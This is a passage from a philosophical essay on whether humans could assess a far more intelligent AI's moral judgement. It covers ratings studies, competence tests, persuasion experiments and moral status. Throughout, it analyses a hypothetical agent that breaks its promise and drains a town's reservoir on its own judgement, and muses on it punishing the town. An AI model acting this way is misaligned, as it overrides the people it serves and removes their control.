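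But an owner who never understood the reason would struggle to notice if his friend's later advice was wrong. Understanding is therefore a useful safeguard, whatever other value it has. If the townspeople understood the agent's reasons for one verdict, they could use them to check the next, but if those reasons rest on concepts that no human could acquire, they can only defer to the agent or refuse its advice.

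### What people's ratings measure

Researchers have often tested the moral judgement of AI systems by asking ordinary people what they think of it. In an early example, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages. Each passage explained why an act was or wasn't wrong, and the acts ranged from robbing a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. In each pair, one passage was chosen from the best answers by a class of 68 undergraduates, and the other was the first answer given by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model.

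Nobody told the participants that a computer was involved, and only seven guessed. They compared the passages on ten qualities. Scores could range from −10 (always favouring GPT-4) to +10 (always favouring the student). The median was −3 for intelligence, −2 for rationality, and −1 for both virtue and trustworthiness. There was no significant difference in compassion. The researchers then revealed that a computer had produced one passage in each pair and asked which one. Between 58% and 82% of participants got it right, depending on the pair.

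Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with a tougher opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in *The New York Times*. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. Scientific American quotes the researchers as saying that language models "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

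The ratings don't support such a strong conclusion. If Cholbi is right, people recruited online are no better placed to judge Appiah's advice than beginners are to judge a grandmaster's moves. Their ratings show which advice they thought was better, and they may have been responding partly to how it was written. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes their result to style. GPT-4's passages in their study were also about a quarter longer than the students'.

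Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, dealt with some of these problems. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example of his style, and used 20 dilemmas the column had published after GPT-4's release. Their participants included MBA students and a small panel of clergy and academics with expertise in ethics. When people had to choose without knowing the source, they preferred GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The experts preferred it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them took part in this comparison, too few to rule out a clear preference either way.

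In a second experiment, the researchers divided 642 people into three groups. The first group saw only the dilemmas and said they would rather have advice from a human expert 72.6% of the time. The second read both pieces of advice, labelled by source, and preferred the human's 53.2% of the time. The third read the same advice without labels and preferred the human's 46.3% of the time. The labels changed how useful people thought the advice was. *A moral Turing test* similarly found that people agreed more with moral justifications they believed a human had written, whether or not that belief was correct.

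### Marking the reasoning

A better test might examine how a model reaches its verdicts. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, explains the distinction in an interview with UAB Reporter (2026). A model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, but it is competent only if it bases them on morally relevant considerations.

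Fluent answers make the two easy to confuse. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a humanlike mind behind fluent language, much as people see faces in clouds. A model's training data may also include the standard moral puzzles and what people have written about them. Haas and colleagues therefore want testers to invent cases that are not in any model's training data, including an unusual one about artificial insemination and family relationships.

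They also want testers to change details of each case and see which changes affect the answer. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but is usually acceptable if you are planning a surprise party, so a competent model's answer should depend on the party but not on whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. This is a clear improvement on asking people which answer they like, because testers don't need to know the right verdict about every case, though they do need to know which details matter. The researchers accept that no test, however clever, will overcome the differences in moral values between cultures. May doesn't think current AI systems are morally competent, though he says future ones might be.

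Other researchers ask experts to list what a good answer should consider. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) uses marking schemes that philosophers wrote for 1,000 dilemmas. Leading models' answers covered only about 60% to 75% of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, suspected that these low scores were partly due to the test, so they asked models to write marking schemes themselves, as the philosophers had done. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the schemes from three leading models covered between 84% and 89% of the philosophers' points. In a comparison with 11 models, the philosophers also missed more than twice as many of the models' points as the models missed of the philosophers' points.

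Under the original test, a judge better than the philosophers would lose marks for leaving out a consideration they wrongly thought important, and gain none for adding one they had missed. Zhu and Lazar do count the additions, but somebody has to decide whether these are insights or padding. In their study, the model GPT-5.4 helped to identify the points that only one side had made, and its own schemes came out best, with more than four extra points for every one they missed. Listing considerations also may not require very good judgement. A small model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, covered 86% of the philosophers' points when it wrote a scheme but only about 54% when it answered the dilemmas.

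*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) describes an "acute bootstrapping problem" in using one language model to judge another's moral competence. People can't rely on the judging model unless they already know that it is competent, which is Cholbi's problem again.

### Why being convinced is weak evidence

The townspeople have reason to be cautious about trying to recognise good judgement by listening to the agent argue. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, involving 6,923 people, that compared AI systems with human persuaders. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again.

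The strongest human persuaders were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the proposals and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims a group of persuaders made predicted how persuasive they were better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims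 a persuader made barely correlated (0.05) with how much participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

A very skilful speaker can often convince you whether they are right or wrong, so being convinced is only weak evidence that they are right. Good behaviour is similarly weak evidence that a machine is safe if the machine would behave well either way. Suppose a speaker is equally likely to be right or wrong, and would convince you 95% of the time when right and 90% when wrong. Being convinced raises the probability that the speaker is right from 50% to only about 51%.

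Three of the experiments were about policy. In the fourth, people gave more to the charity Save the Children when an AI system made the appeal than when professional fundraisers did. All four took place between strangers, and most of the effect wore off. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months after a conversation about policy, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation appeals, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to give. This should reassure the town only a little, because an agent next door could repeat the conversation as often as it liked. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* found that an early chatbot also swayed people's moral opinions, even though its moral advice was inconsistent.

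### Checks that a weaker judge can make

Some checks on moral judgement don't depend on how convincing an answer sounds. The easiest is to ask the same question in different ways. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. Nobody needs moral expertise to see that the labels shouldn't matter. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests for transitivity, which requires a judge who ranks honesty above loyalty and loyalty above courtesy to rank honesty above courtesy. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes measuring moral competence by structural conditions, without a human baseline, which would be useful if no human is good enough to supply one.

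Consistency can't show that a judge is right. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, two OpenAI models each received the same moral dilemmas 1,000 times. One dilemma was whether to pull a lever and divert a runaway trolley, killing one person to save several. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7% of the time, while o1-mini answered yes 99.2% of the time. A model that always answered no would have been just as consistent. The other dilemma was whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. GPT-4o never answered yes, while o1-mini did 40.1% of the time. Readers who think o1-mini was the better judge probably already thought it could be right to push him.

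A large gap in intelligence also makes apparent inconsistency harder to interpret. A small child may think his mother is being arbitrary when she lets him eat one mushroom but not another that looks the same. If the agent drained one reservoir but not another that looked identical, it might be inconsistent, or it might have noticed a difference that the townspeople couldn't see.

They can also check the facts on which a moral verdict depends. If the agent says that it drained the reservoir because the dam would have burst by March, engineers can inspect the dam. Such checks work best outside the conversation with the agent, since participants in the persuasion experiments missed falsehoods that a fact-check could find. They would expose a judge who was careless or dishonest about evidence, but not one who knew all the facts and cared about the wrong things. A good factual record could even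 mislead people. After ten years of perfect rainfall forecasts, the townspeople might start trusting the agent about what they owe one another, although skill at forecasting doesn't guarantee good moral judgement.

Checking an argument is often easier than thinking of it, so the town could ask the agent to break its case into steps small enough for people to examine. They would catch faulty inferences and unsupported factual assumptions. But suppose the agent argues that it is always right to do whatever reduces suffering most, that draining the reservoir did this, and that the draining was therefore right. The inference is valid, but people who reject the conclusion may reject the first premise, and checking the logic can't settle whether that premise is true. The agent could also leave out a consideration that would have defeated its case. And in an argument of 200 steps, even if each step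 independently has a 99% chance of being sound, the chance that they all are is only about 13%.

Another check is to see whether separate judges agree. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how much this could help. If eleven judges each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and reach their answers independently, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. With 101 such judges, it will be right about 98% of the time. Comparing judges' answers is a good way to catch mistakes peculiar to one judge, but when judges share a mistake, their agreement makes the wrong answer look more certain. If each of the 101 judges has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time.

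Independent opinions are also hard to find. Goldman pointed out that if a guru's followers believe whatever he says, their agreement adds nothing to his own opinion. Agreement among copies of the agent would also add nothing, and agreement among language models trained on much the same text might add little. Agreement between minds with very different histories would be stronger evidence. But if they disagreed, the town couldn't tell whether one of them had made a mistake or they had different values.

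History provides a test that is closer to a chess result, because a method of moral reasoning must produce its answer before the correct one is revealed. Suppose we give a method only the facts and arguments available in 1700 and ask about slavery. Slavery was then legal throughout the European colonies in the Americas, and Britain didn't pass its act to abolish it in most of its colonies until 1833. But in 1688 a group of Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, had already protested against slavery by appealing to the rule that we should treat others as we want them to treat us. A method that only repeated the majority opinion of 1700 would fail the test, while one that gave weight to the Quakers' argument might pass. The test is difficult to run fairly, because people today can't forget what happened later, and a language model would have to be trained only on texts written before the chosen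 date.

The more serious problem is deciding which reforms count as correct answers. An examiner in 1910 might well have included eugenics. Indiana had passed a compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and many educated people thought such laws were progress. That examiner would have failed any method that rejected them. If present opinion contains an equally bad mistake, a test based on it will favour methods that make the same mistake. Examiners can reduce the risk by using only reforms that people now accept for many different reasons, and by investigating a method's disagreements with present opinion before counting them as errors.

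Even a fair version of the test covers only reforms that humans eventually reached on their own. A method could pass and still fail on questions beyond human understanding. But suppose a method applied to the evidence available in 1700 led to the conclusion that slavery was wrong. If it now led to the conclusion that something the townspeople do every day is wrong, they would have good reason to look into it, but not yet enough reason to obey.

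## How could a far more intelligent being judge human morality?

Suppose the everyday practice the agent condemned after watching the town for a year was eating bacon from factory farms. The townspeople have to decide whether to believe the agent, and the agent has to decide which standard to judge them by and whether to blame them.

Humans are in the agent's position when they judge children and animals. The gap in intelligence between a parent and a five-year-old is much smaller than the one between the agent and the town, and it closes as the child grows up. Still, judging children and animals is the only experience people have of evaluating less intelligent beings.

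### Children

When a two-year-old bites her brother, her parents tell her that biting is wrong and try to stop her from doing it again. They judge the bite by their own standard, which she has barely begun to learn, but they don't conclude that she is wicked.

Criminal law makes a similar distinction. Most countries set a minimum age of criminal responsibility and treat anyone younger as incapable of committing a crime. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 24* (2019) encourages governments to raise this age to at least 14, citing evidence that adolescents' brains are still developing. The minimum age in England and Wales is 10. Until 1998, English courts presumed that a child aged 10 to 13 was incapable of crime unless the prosecution proved that the child had known the act was seriously wrong and not just naughty.

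A common defence of such exemptions is the principle that "ought implies can", usually credited to Kant. A man who can't swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning child, though he may have a duty to shout for help. The two-year-old is physically able to keep her mouth shut, but she can't yet understand why she should. By the time she is five, she can also stop because her parents tell her to, even if she can't understand their reason.

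The townspeople are in a similar position once the agent has made its announcement. They can all give up bacon, whether or not they understand why they should. But the five-year-old has good reason to trust her parents, who have looked after her all her life, while the town's experience of the agent is mainly of a broken promise and an empty reservoir. If the agent blames the townspeople for not obeying at once, it has to show that they had good reason to trust it.

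In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson contrasted resenting people with managing them. If someone treads on your hand, you will probably resent it if he did it out of contempt, but not if he slipped, though you still regard him as an ordinary adult. With some people, resentment seems out of place. The Open University's notes on Strawson distinguish people who are normally responsible but were temporarily not themselves from people who aren't fully responsible because of who or how they are, such as a child or an addict. Strawson thought it appropriate to take an "objective attitude" towards such people, seeing them as people to manage, train or cure. If you saw someone entirely in this way, you could fight him or even negotiate with him, but you couldn't quarrel or reason with him.

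Parents move between these attitudes as their children grow, managing a toddler's tantrum but resenting a teenager's lie. The agent could take the objective attitude towards the whole town, and the townspeople might find this more insulting than its anger. This attitude would also be partly mistaken, because the townspeople make promises, apologise and give one another reasons, and they understood the agent's promise well enough to rely on it. The agent could treat them as responsible in those matters and still regard them as children in others.

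### Do animals act for moral reasons?

Animals are harder to classify than children, because nobody expects them to grow into responsible adults. In an experiment published in 1964, Jules Masserman and colleagues taught rhesus monkeys to pull chains for food, then set up one of the chains to give another monkey an electric shock. Most of the monkeys began avoiding that chain, and one pulled no chain at all for 12 days. It may have gone hungry for the other monkey's sake, or just because it found the other's distress unpleasant to watch.

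The primatologist Frans de Waal saw empathy of this kind as a building block of morality. In 2003 he and Sarah Brosnan reported that capuchin monkeys who would normally exchange a token for a piece of cucumber often refused after seeing another monkey get a grape. But the capuchins were objecting to a bad deal for themselves, and de Waal was reluctant to call even a chimpanzee a moral being because he saw little evidence that animals judge conduct that doesn't directly affect them.

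In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), Mark Rowlands calls a creature a moral subject if it acts for moral reasons, and a moral agent if it is also responsible for what it does. A monkey that holds back because another's pain upsets it can be a moral subject, even if it can't ask whether its feeling is justified. Followers of Kant, such as Christine Korsgaard, think that acting morally requires the ability to ask whether to act on a motive. Rowlands replies that this ability doesn't explain how a creature gains control over its motives, because it may have no more control over its thoughts about them than over the motives themselves.

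The agent might see people much as Rowlands sees the monkey. It can observe that the townspeople care about one another, and that much of what they call reflection is finding excuses for what they already wanted. It could conclude that they act for moral reasons but aren't responsible for what they do. They would still be kind, but they would deserve neither praise nor blame for their actions. The agent would also have to explain why its reflection gives it a kind of control that theirs doesn't give them.

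### The pigs of Saint-Marcel

People have sometimes blamed animals for their actions. Historians have collected more than 200 records of European authorities taking legal action against animals, most often pigs.

On 5 September 1379, Perrinot Muet was minding pigs at Saint-Marcel-lès-Jussey, in the county of Burgundy, when one of them cried out. Three sows ran at him and knocked him down, and he died soon afterwards. The local prior had the right to administer justice, and his officer locked up all the pigs, including some of the prior's own, so that nobody could accuse the prior of negligence. The prior asked Philip the Bold, Duke of Burgundy, to let him execute three or four pigs and release the rest. In a letter dated 12 September, the duke permitted the execution of the three sows and one of the prior's pigs, and freed the others, although they had been present at the death.

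Later accounts say a court condemned the rest of the pigs as accomplices because their cries showed they approved of the attack. The duke's letter describes no trial, and the only reason it gives for holding the other pigs is that a witness had found them with the sows.

A pig tried in a medieval court couldn't have understood the accusation. At least one jurist, Philippe de Beaumanoir, argued in about 1283 that animals can't be responsible for what they do because they know nothing of good and evil. Some courts tried hard to be fair by human standards. In 1457, a court at Savigny in Burgundy condemned a sow for killing a five-year-old boy but didn't condemn her six piglets. They had blood on them, but nobody could show that they had eaten any of him.

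These cases make more sense as a way for people to deal with one another. In Popular Science's *In medieval France, murderous pigs faced trial and execution*, the historian Sven Gins suggests courts wanted to know whether an owner had been careless, or even whether parents had left an unwanted child near the pigs. Another historian, Damian Kempf, thinks executing the pig restored an order in which God had made animals to serve people.

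If the agent punished the town for breaking a rule that nobody there could understand, perhaps to settle some matter with others of its kind, the townspeople would be in the position of the sows. The agent might be right that they had done something terrible, just as the villagers were right that Perrinot's death was terrible. The agent might be right to stop them, as the villagers would have been right to pen the sows. But it couldn't reasonably claim that the townspeople deserved to suffer.

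### Three verdicts on bacon

People kill more than a billion pigs a year. In many countries, a breeding sow spends most of each pregnancy in a metal crate too narrow to turn around in. The agent could judge this treatment by its own standard, by the town's, or by what it could reasonably expect of beings with human limits.

Nobody in the town can be sure what the agent's own standard implies. If the agent agrees with Sidgwick, it will count a pig's pain as much as equal pain in a person, and factory farming may be one of the worst things people have ever done. If it cares only about patterns that exist nowhere else, it may be appalled by ploughing, which can destroy such patterns, and have no objection to keeping pigs in crates.

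Most people in the town believe that it is wrong to make an animal suffer badly for a trivial reason, and they would report a neighbour who kept a dog in such a crate. The agent could combine this belief with the facts about pigs and conclude that the townspeople are acting wrongly by their own standard, even though that standard might seem to permit eating bacon because nearly everybody does it. The agent would probably do this better than any of them, because it can consider all their beliefs at once.

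Even so, the being would have to decide which of people's conflicting beliefs to treat as basic. They could become consistent by giving up bacon or by ceasing to care about the dog. Lu's example of the neighbour who professes strict rules but breaks one to avert a disaster suggests that we shouldn't infer people's principles directly from either their words or their actions.

Courts have long judged people by what they could reasonably expect of them. In 1947, two men in an English hospital became paralysed after spinal injections, apparently because disinfectant had seeped into the anaesthetic through invisible cracks in its glass containers. The Court of Appeal ruled in 1954 that the hospital had not been negligent, because the danger was unknown in 1947. A hospital that took the same risk after the danger became known could not have used that defence.

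Doing what everyone else does isn't always a defence either. In 1932, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs responsible for losing two barges in a storm, partly because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but the judge, Learned Hand, wrote that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

If the agent judges people in this way, its verdict on eating bacon will vary from person to person. A child who eats what her father cooks has done nothing blameworthy, and her father may never have seen inside a pig farm. The mayor has read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975), accepts its argument and can easily afford beans, but he eats bacon because he likes it. The agent could fairly blame him for that, since he needed no superhuman insight to see what was wrong, but not for destroying a pattern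 in mud that no human had ever thought of valuing.

Only the standard of what can reasonably be expected of people gives "human-level morality" a fairly definite meaning. The agent's own standard would place human conduct somewhere on a scale, but people might have no idea what the scale measured. By the town's standard, the human level would change from one town to the next. Under reasonable expectation, the agent asks how well a being with human knowledge, memory and reasoning ability could behave. This is partly a question about human abilities, which the agent is in a good position to answer. "Human-level" would then mean the best conduct people are capable of, or perhaps what they can manage without heroic effort. Most people might fall short of that level, whereas on Lu's definition the human level is the average.

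The definition still depends on a view of what good conduct is. The agent can use human limits to decide how much to expect of people, but to work out how well people could treat pigs, it also needs a standard for what treating pigs well involves. That standard could be its own, the town's or some other.

### Blame from a judge who sees every cause

Suppose the agent knows everything that led the mayor to eat bacon, including his genes, his upbringing and the state of his brain at breakfast. The mayor might then seem blameless.

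People sometimes react this way to much less information. The philosopher Gary Watson wrote about Robert Harris, who murdered two teenage boys in California in 1978 and then ate what was left of their hamburgers. Readers are horrified until they learn about the violence and rejection that Harris suffered as a child, and then many no longer know what to feel. Yet his childhood doesn't show that he killed the boys by accident or didn't know what he was doing.

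Strawson argued similarly against the idea that blame would be out of place if every act had a cause. We normally excuse people because they didn't know what they were doing, couldn't help it or weren't capable of ordinary relationships. Discovering that all conduct has causes wouldn't show that everyone is ignorant or immature. The mayor knew about the crates and didn't care enough to eat something else, and that would still be true if we could fully explain his indifference.

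Strawson's son Galen argues that nobody can be ultimately responsible for anything. You act as you do because of the way you are, so to be ultimately responsible for an act, you would have to be responsible for the way you are. You would have to have chosen to be that way, but you would have made that choice because of the way you already were. The same problem arises for each earlier choice, back to a time before you could choose anything. If this argument works, it applies to every mind, including the agent's. An agent that used it to excuse the mayor would also have to excuse itself for draining the reservoir, and the town would have no more reason to blame the agent than to blame the mayor.

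If the argument fails, knowing every cause might make blame more accurate. The agent would know things that human judges have to guess, such as which townspeople had honestly tried to find out about pig farms, which had changed the subject whenever they came up, and how close the mayor came to ordering beans.

The agent might not actually feel any resentment. P. F. Strawson thought that people could hardly give up resentment and gratitude, because these feelings are part of human relationships. The agent may have no such relationship with anyone in the town. Bakker also suggests that blame depends on not seeing the causes of an act. If so, a mind like the agent's might never blame anyone, but that wouldn't show that nobody deserved blame.

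### Would our interests count for less?

A low opinion of human conduct wouldn't entitle the agent to ignore human interests. A murderer's toothache still matters, for example, even though he has behaved terribly. The agent might instead give human interests less weight because humans are less capable than it is, which would be a claim about their moral status.

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan argues that people whose abilities had been greatly improved by technology would not have a higher moral status than everyone else. He thinks a being has the full status of a person once it can reason about what to do and answer for its conduct, and that being better at these things adds nothing to its status. Rawls compared this kind of equality to that of points in a circle, which are all equally inside it even though some are nearer the centre.

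Ordinary beliefs about people fit this view. In his essay on superhuman moral standing, Schwitzgebel points out that people with stormier emotions may feel more joy and suffering, but we don't normally think they deserve more consideration. We don't think so about people who are more rational, productive or creative either.

Jeff McMahan has raised a difficulty for any such threshold. If greater mental capacities explain why killing a person is worse than killing a dog, it isn't clear why still greater capacities should make no further difference. Nicholas Agar argues there may well be a moral status above ours. Rocks have no moral status, mice have some and people have more, and we have little reason to think the series stops with us. The fact that we can't describe a higher status is weak evidence against it, since mice can't describe ours. Agar thinks it would be wrong to create beings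 with such a status, because they might be entitled to sacrifice people in emergencies, much as people sacrifice animals in medical research.

Thomas Douglas also thinks Buchanan's defence of the threshold fails, but he is less worried about the result. Ordinary people might lose some of their protection against harm, but the new beings would have more protection than anyone has now, so the overall distribution of protection need not be worse. This does not help the townspeople, who would all be among those losing protection.

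Schwitzgebel describes three ways in which a being might have higher standing than a human. It might have far more of something that already matters, such as the capacity for happiness. A defender of the threshold can reply that the being would still be only our equal. Schwitzgebel thinks this reply might not apply if the being had so much more that the difference became one of kind. Or the being might have the same formal status as a person but deserve more weight in practice because it has more to gain or lose.

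Higher status is different from greater practical weight, which comes from having more wellbeing at stake. Suppose that the draining took one unit of wellbeing from each of the ten thousand townspeople and gave the agent G units, and that an act is right if it does more good than harm in total. If everyone's units count equally, the draining was right only if G was more than 10,000. If each of the agent's units counts w times as much as a townsperson's, it was right if wG was more than 10,000. When w is 100, a gain of just over 100 units is enough. An agent capable of enormous happiness might gain more than 10,000 units and need no special status. The town would lose its water in either case, but an agent that claims only to have more at stake still accepts the townspeople as its equals.

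The second possibility is a capacity that people lack and can't imagine, which Schwitzgebel calls Z. A sea turtle can feel pleasure and pain but can't consider ethical norms, and people can do both. Perhaps Z would raise a being above people as the ability to consider norms raises people above turtles. Someone who thinks moral standing depends on pleasure alone can dismiss this, but someone who thinks it depends on several things has no clear reason to believe humans have them all. But the townspeople couldn't check whether the agent had Z, and it would have an obvious motive to claim it did. The bare possibility of Z gives them no more reason to defer to the agent than the bare possibility of a hidden reason did.

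The third possibility concerns how to count persons. Suppose the agent splits into a hundred copies just before a vote on water rights and merges afterwards. If each person gets one vote, the agent might deserve one, a hundred or something in between. Schwitzgebel thinks there may be no definite answer, and that people might need to treat such a being as one person for some purposes and give it more weight for others. This problem arises even if everyone agrees that all persons are equal.

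### Ranking pigs below us and nobody above

Most of the townspeople think they matter more than pigs, but few would agree that the agent matters more than they do. The threshold view makes these beliefs consistent. If full moral status depends on being able to answer for one's conduct, pigs lack it, while the townspeople and the agent have it equally.

But people drew this line, and they drew it just below themselves. A pig that could argue might draw it at the ability to suffer, and the agent might draw it at the ability to follow a proof of a million steps. To defend their line, the townspeople need a reason that doesn't mention human beings and that they would still accept if it put them on the wrong side. One such reason is that beings that can make promises and answer for them can make claims on one another. Pigs can't do this, but the agent has made a promise to the town. The agent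 could reply that human beings have only a crude version of this ability, just as a dog that looks guilty beside a chewed shoe has only a crude version of human responsibility.

The line also leaves out infants and some people with severe cognitive disabilities. Schwitzgebel mentions the suggestion that they have full status because they belong to humanity. This protects them, but it also makes a being's kind relevant to its status, and the agent belongs to a kind too. One reader of his essay rejects ranking capacities and appeals to the religious belief that God made human beings in his own image. On this view, human dignity is a gift that nobody can grade. The idea protects infants as much as philosophers, but in the medieval version that Kempf describes, it also made animals the servants of human beings.

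The townspeople could instead appeal to loyalty. In *The Human Prejudice*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who decided that the universe would be better without us. He thought we should ask any human who agreed with the aliens which side that person was on. Loyalty lets people favour one another over both pigs and the agent without contradiction. But it also lets the agent favour its own kind over people, so an appeal to loyalty can't show that the agent would be wrong to do this. Another reader of Schwitzgebel's essay argues that people could destroy a superior being that threatened them, just as they kill dangerous animals. But a right of self-defence doesn't depend on rank, since people may defend themselves against their equals.

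The townspeople could also stop ranking themselves above the pigs. Singer thinks that equal interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. On this view, the townspeople could deny that the agent's pain matters more than equal pain of their own, but they would have to deny that their pain matters more than equal pain in a pig. They would also have to accept that the agent might have more at stake than they do.

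Ranking a being below oneself doesn't settle how to treat it. Hume thought people should treat his powerless creatures gently, even though he denied them any claim to justice. Most of the townspeople would rank dogs and pigs well below human beings, yet they take their dogs to the vet and buy bacon from farms that keep sows in crates. If the agent ranked the townspeople below itself, they could ask it to treat them as they treat their dogs, because lesser beings can still suffer, but they would have trouble explaining why that reason doesn't also apply to pigs.
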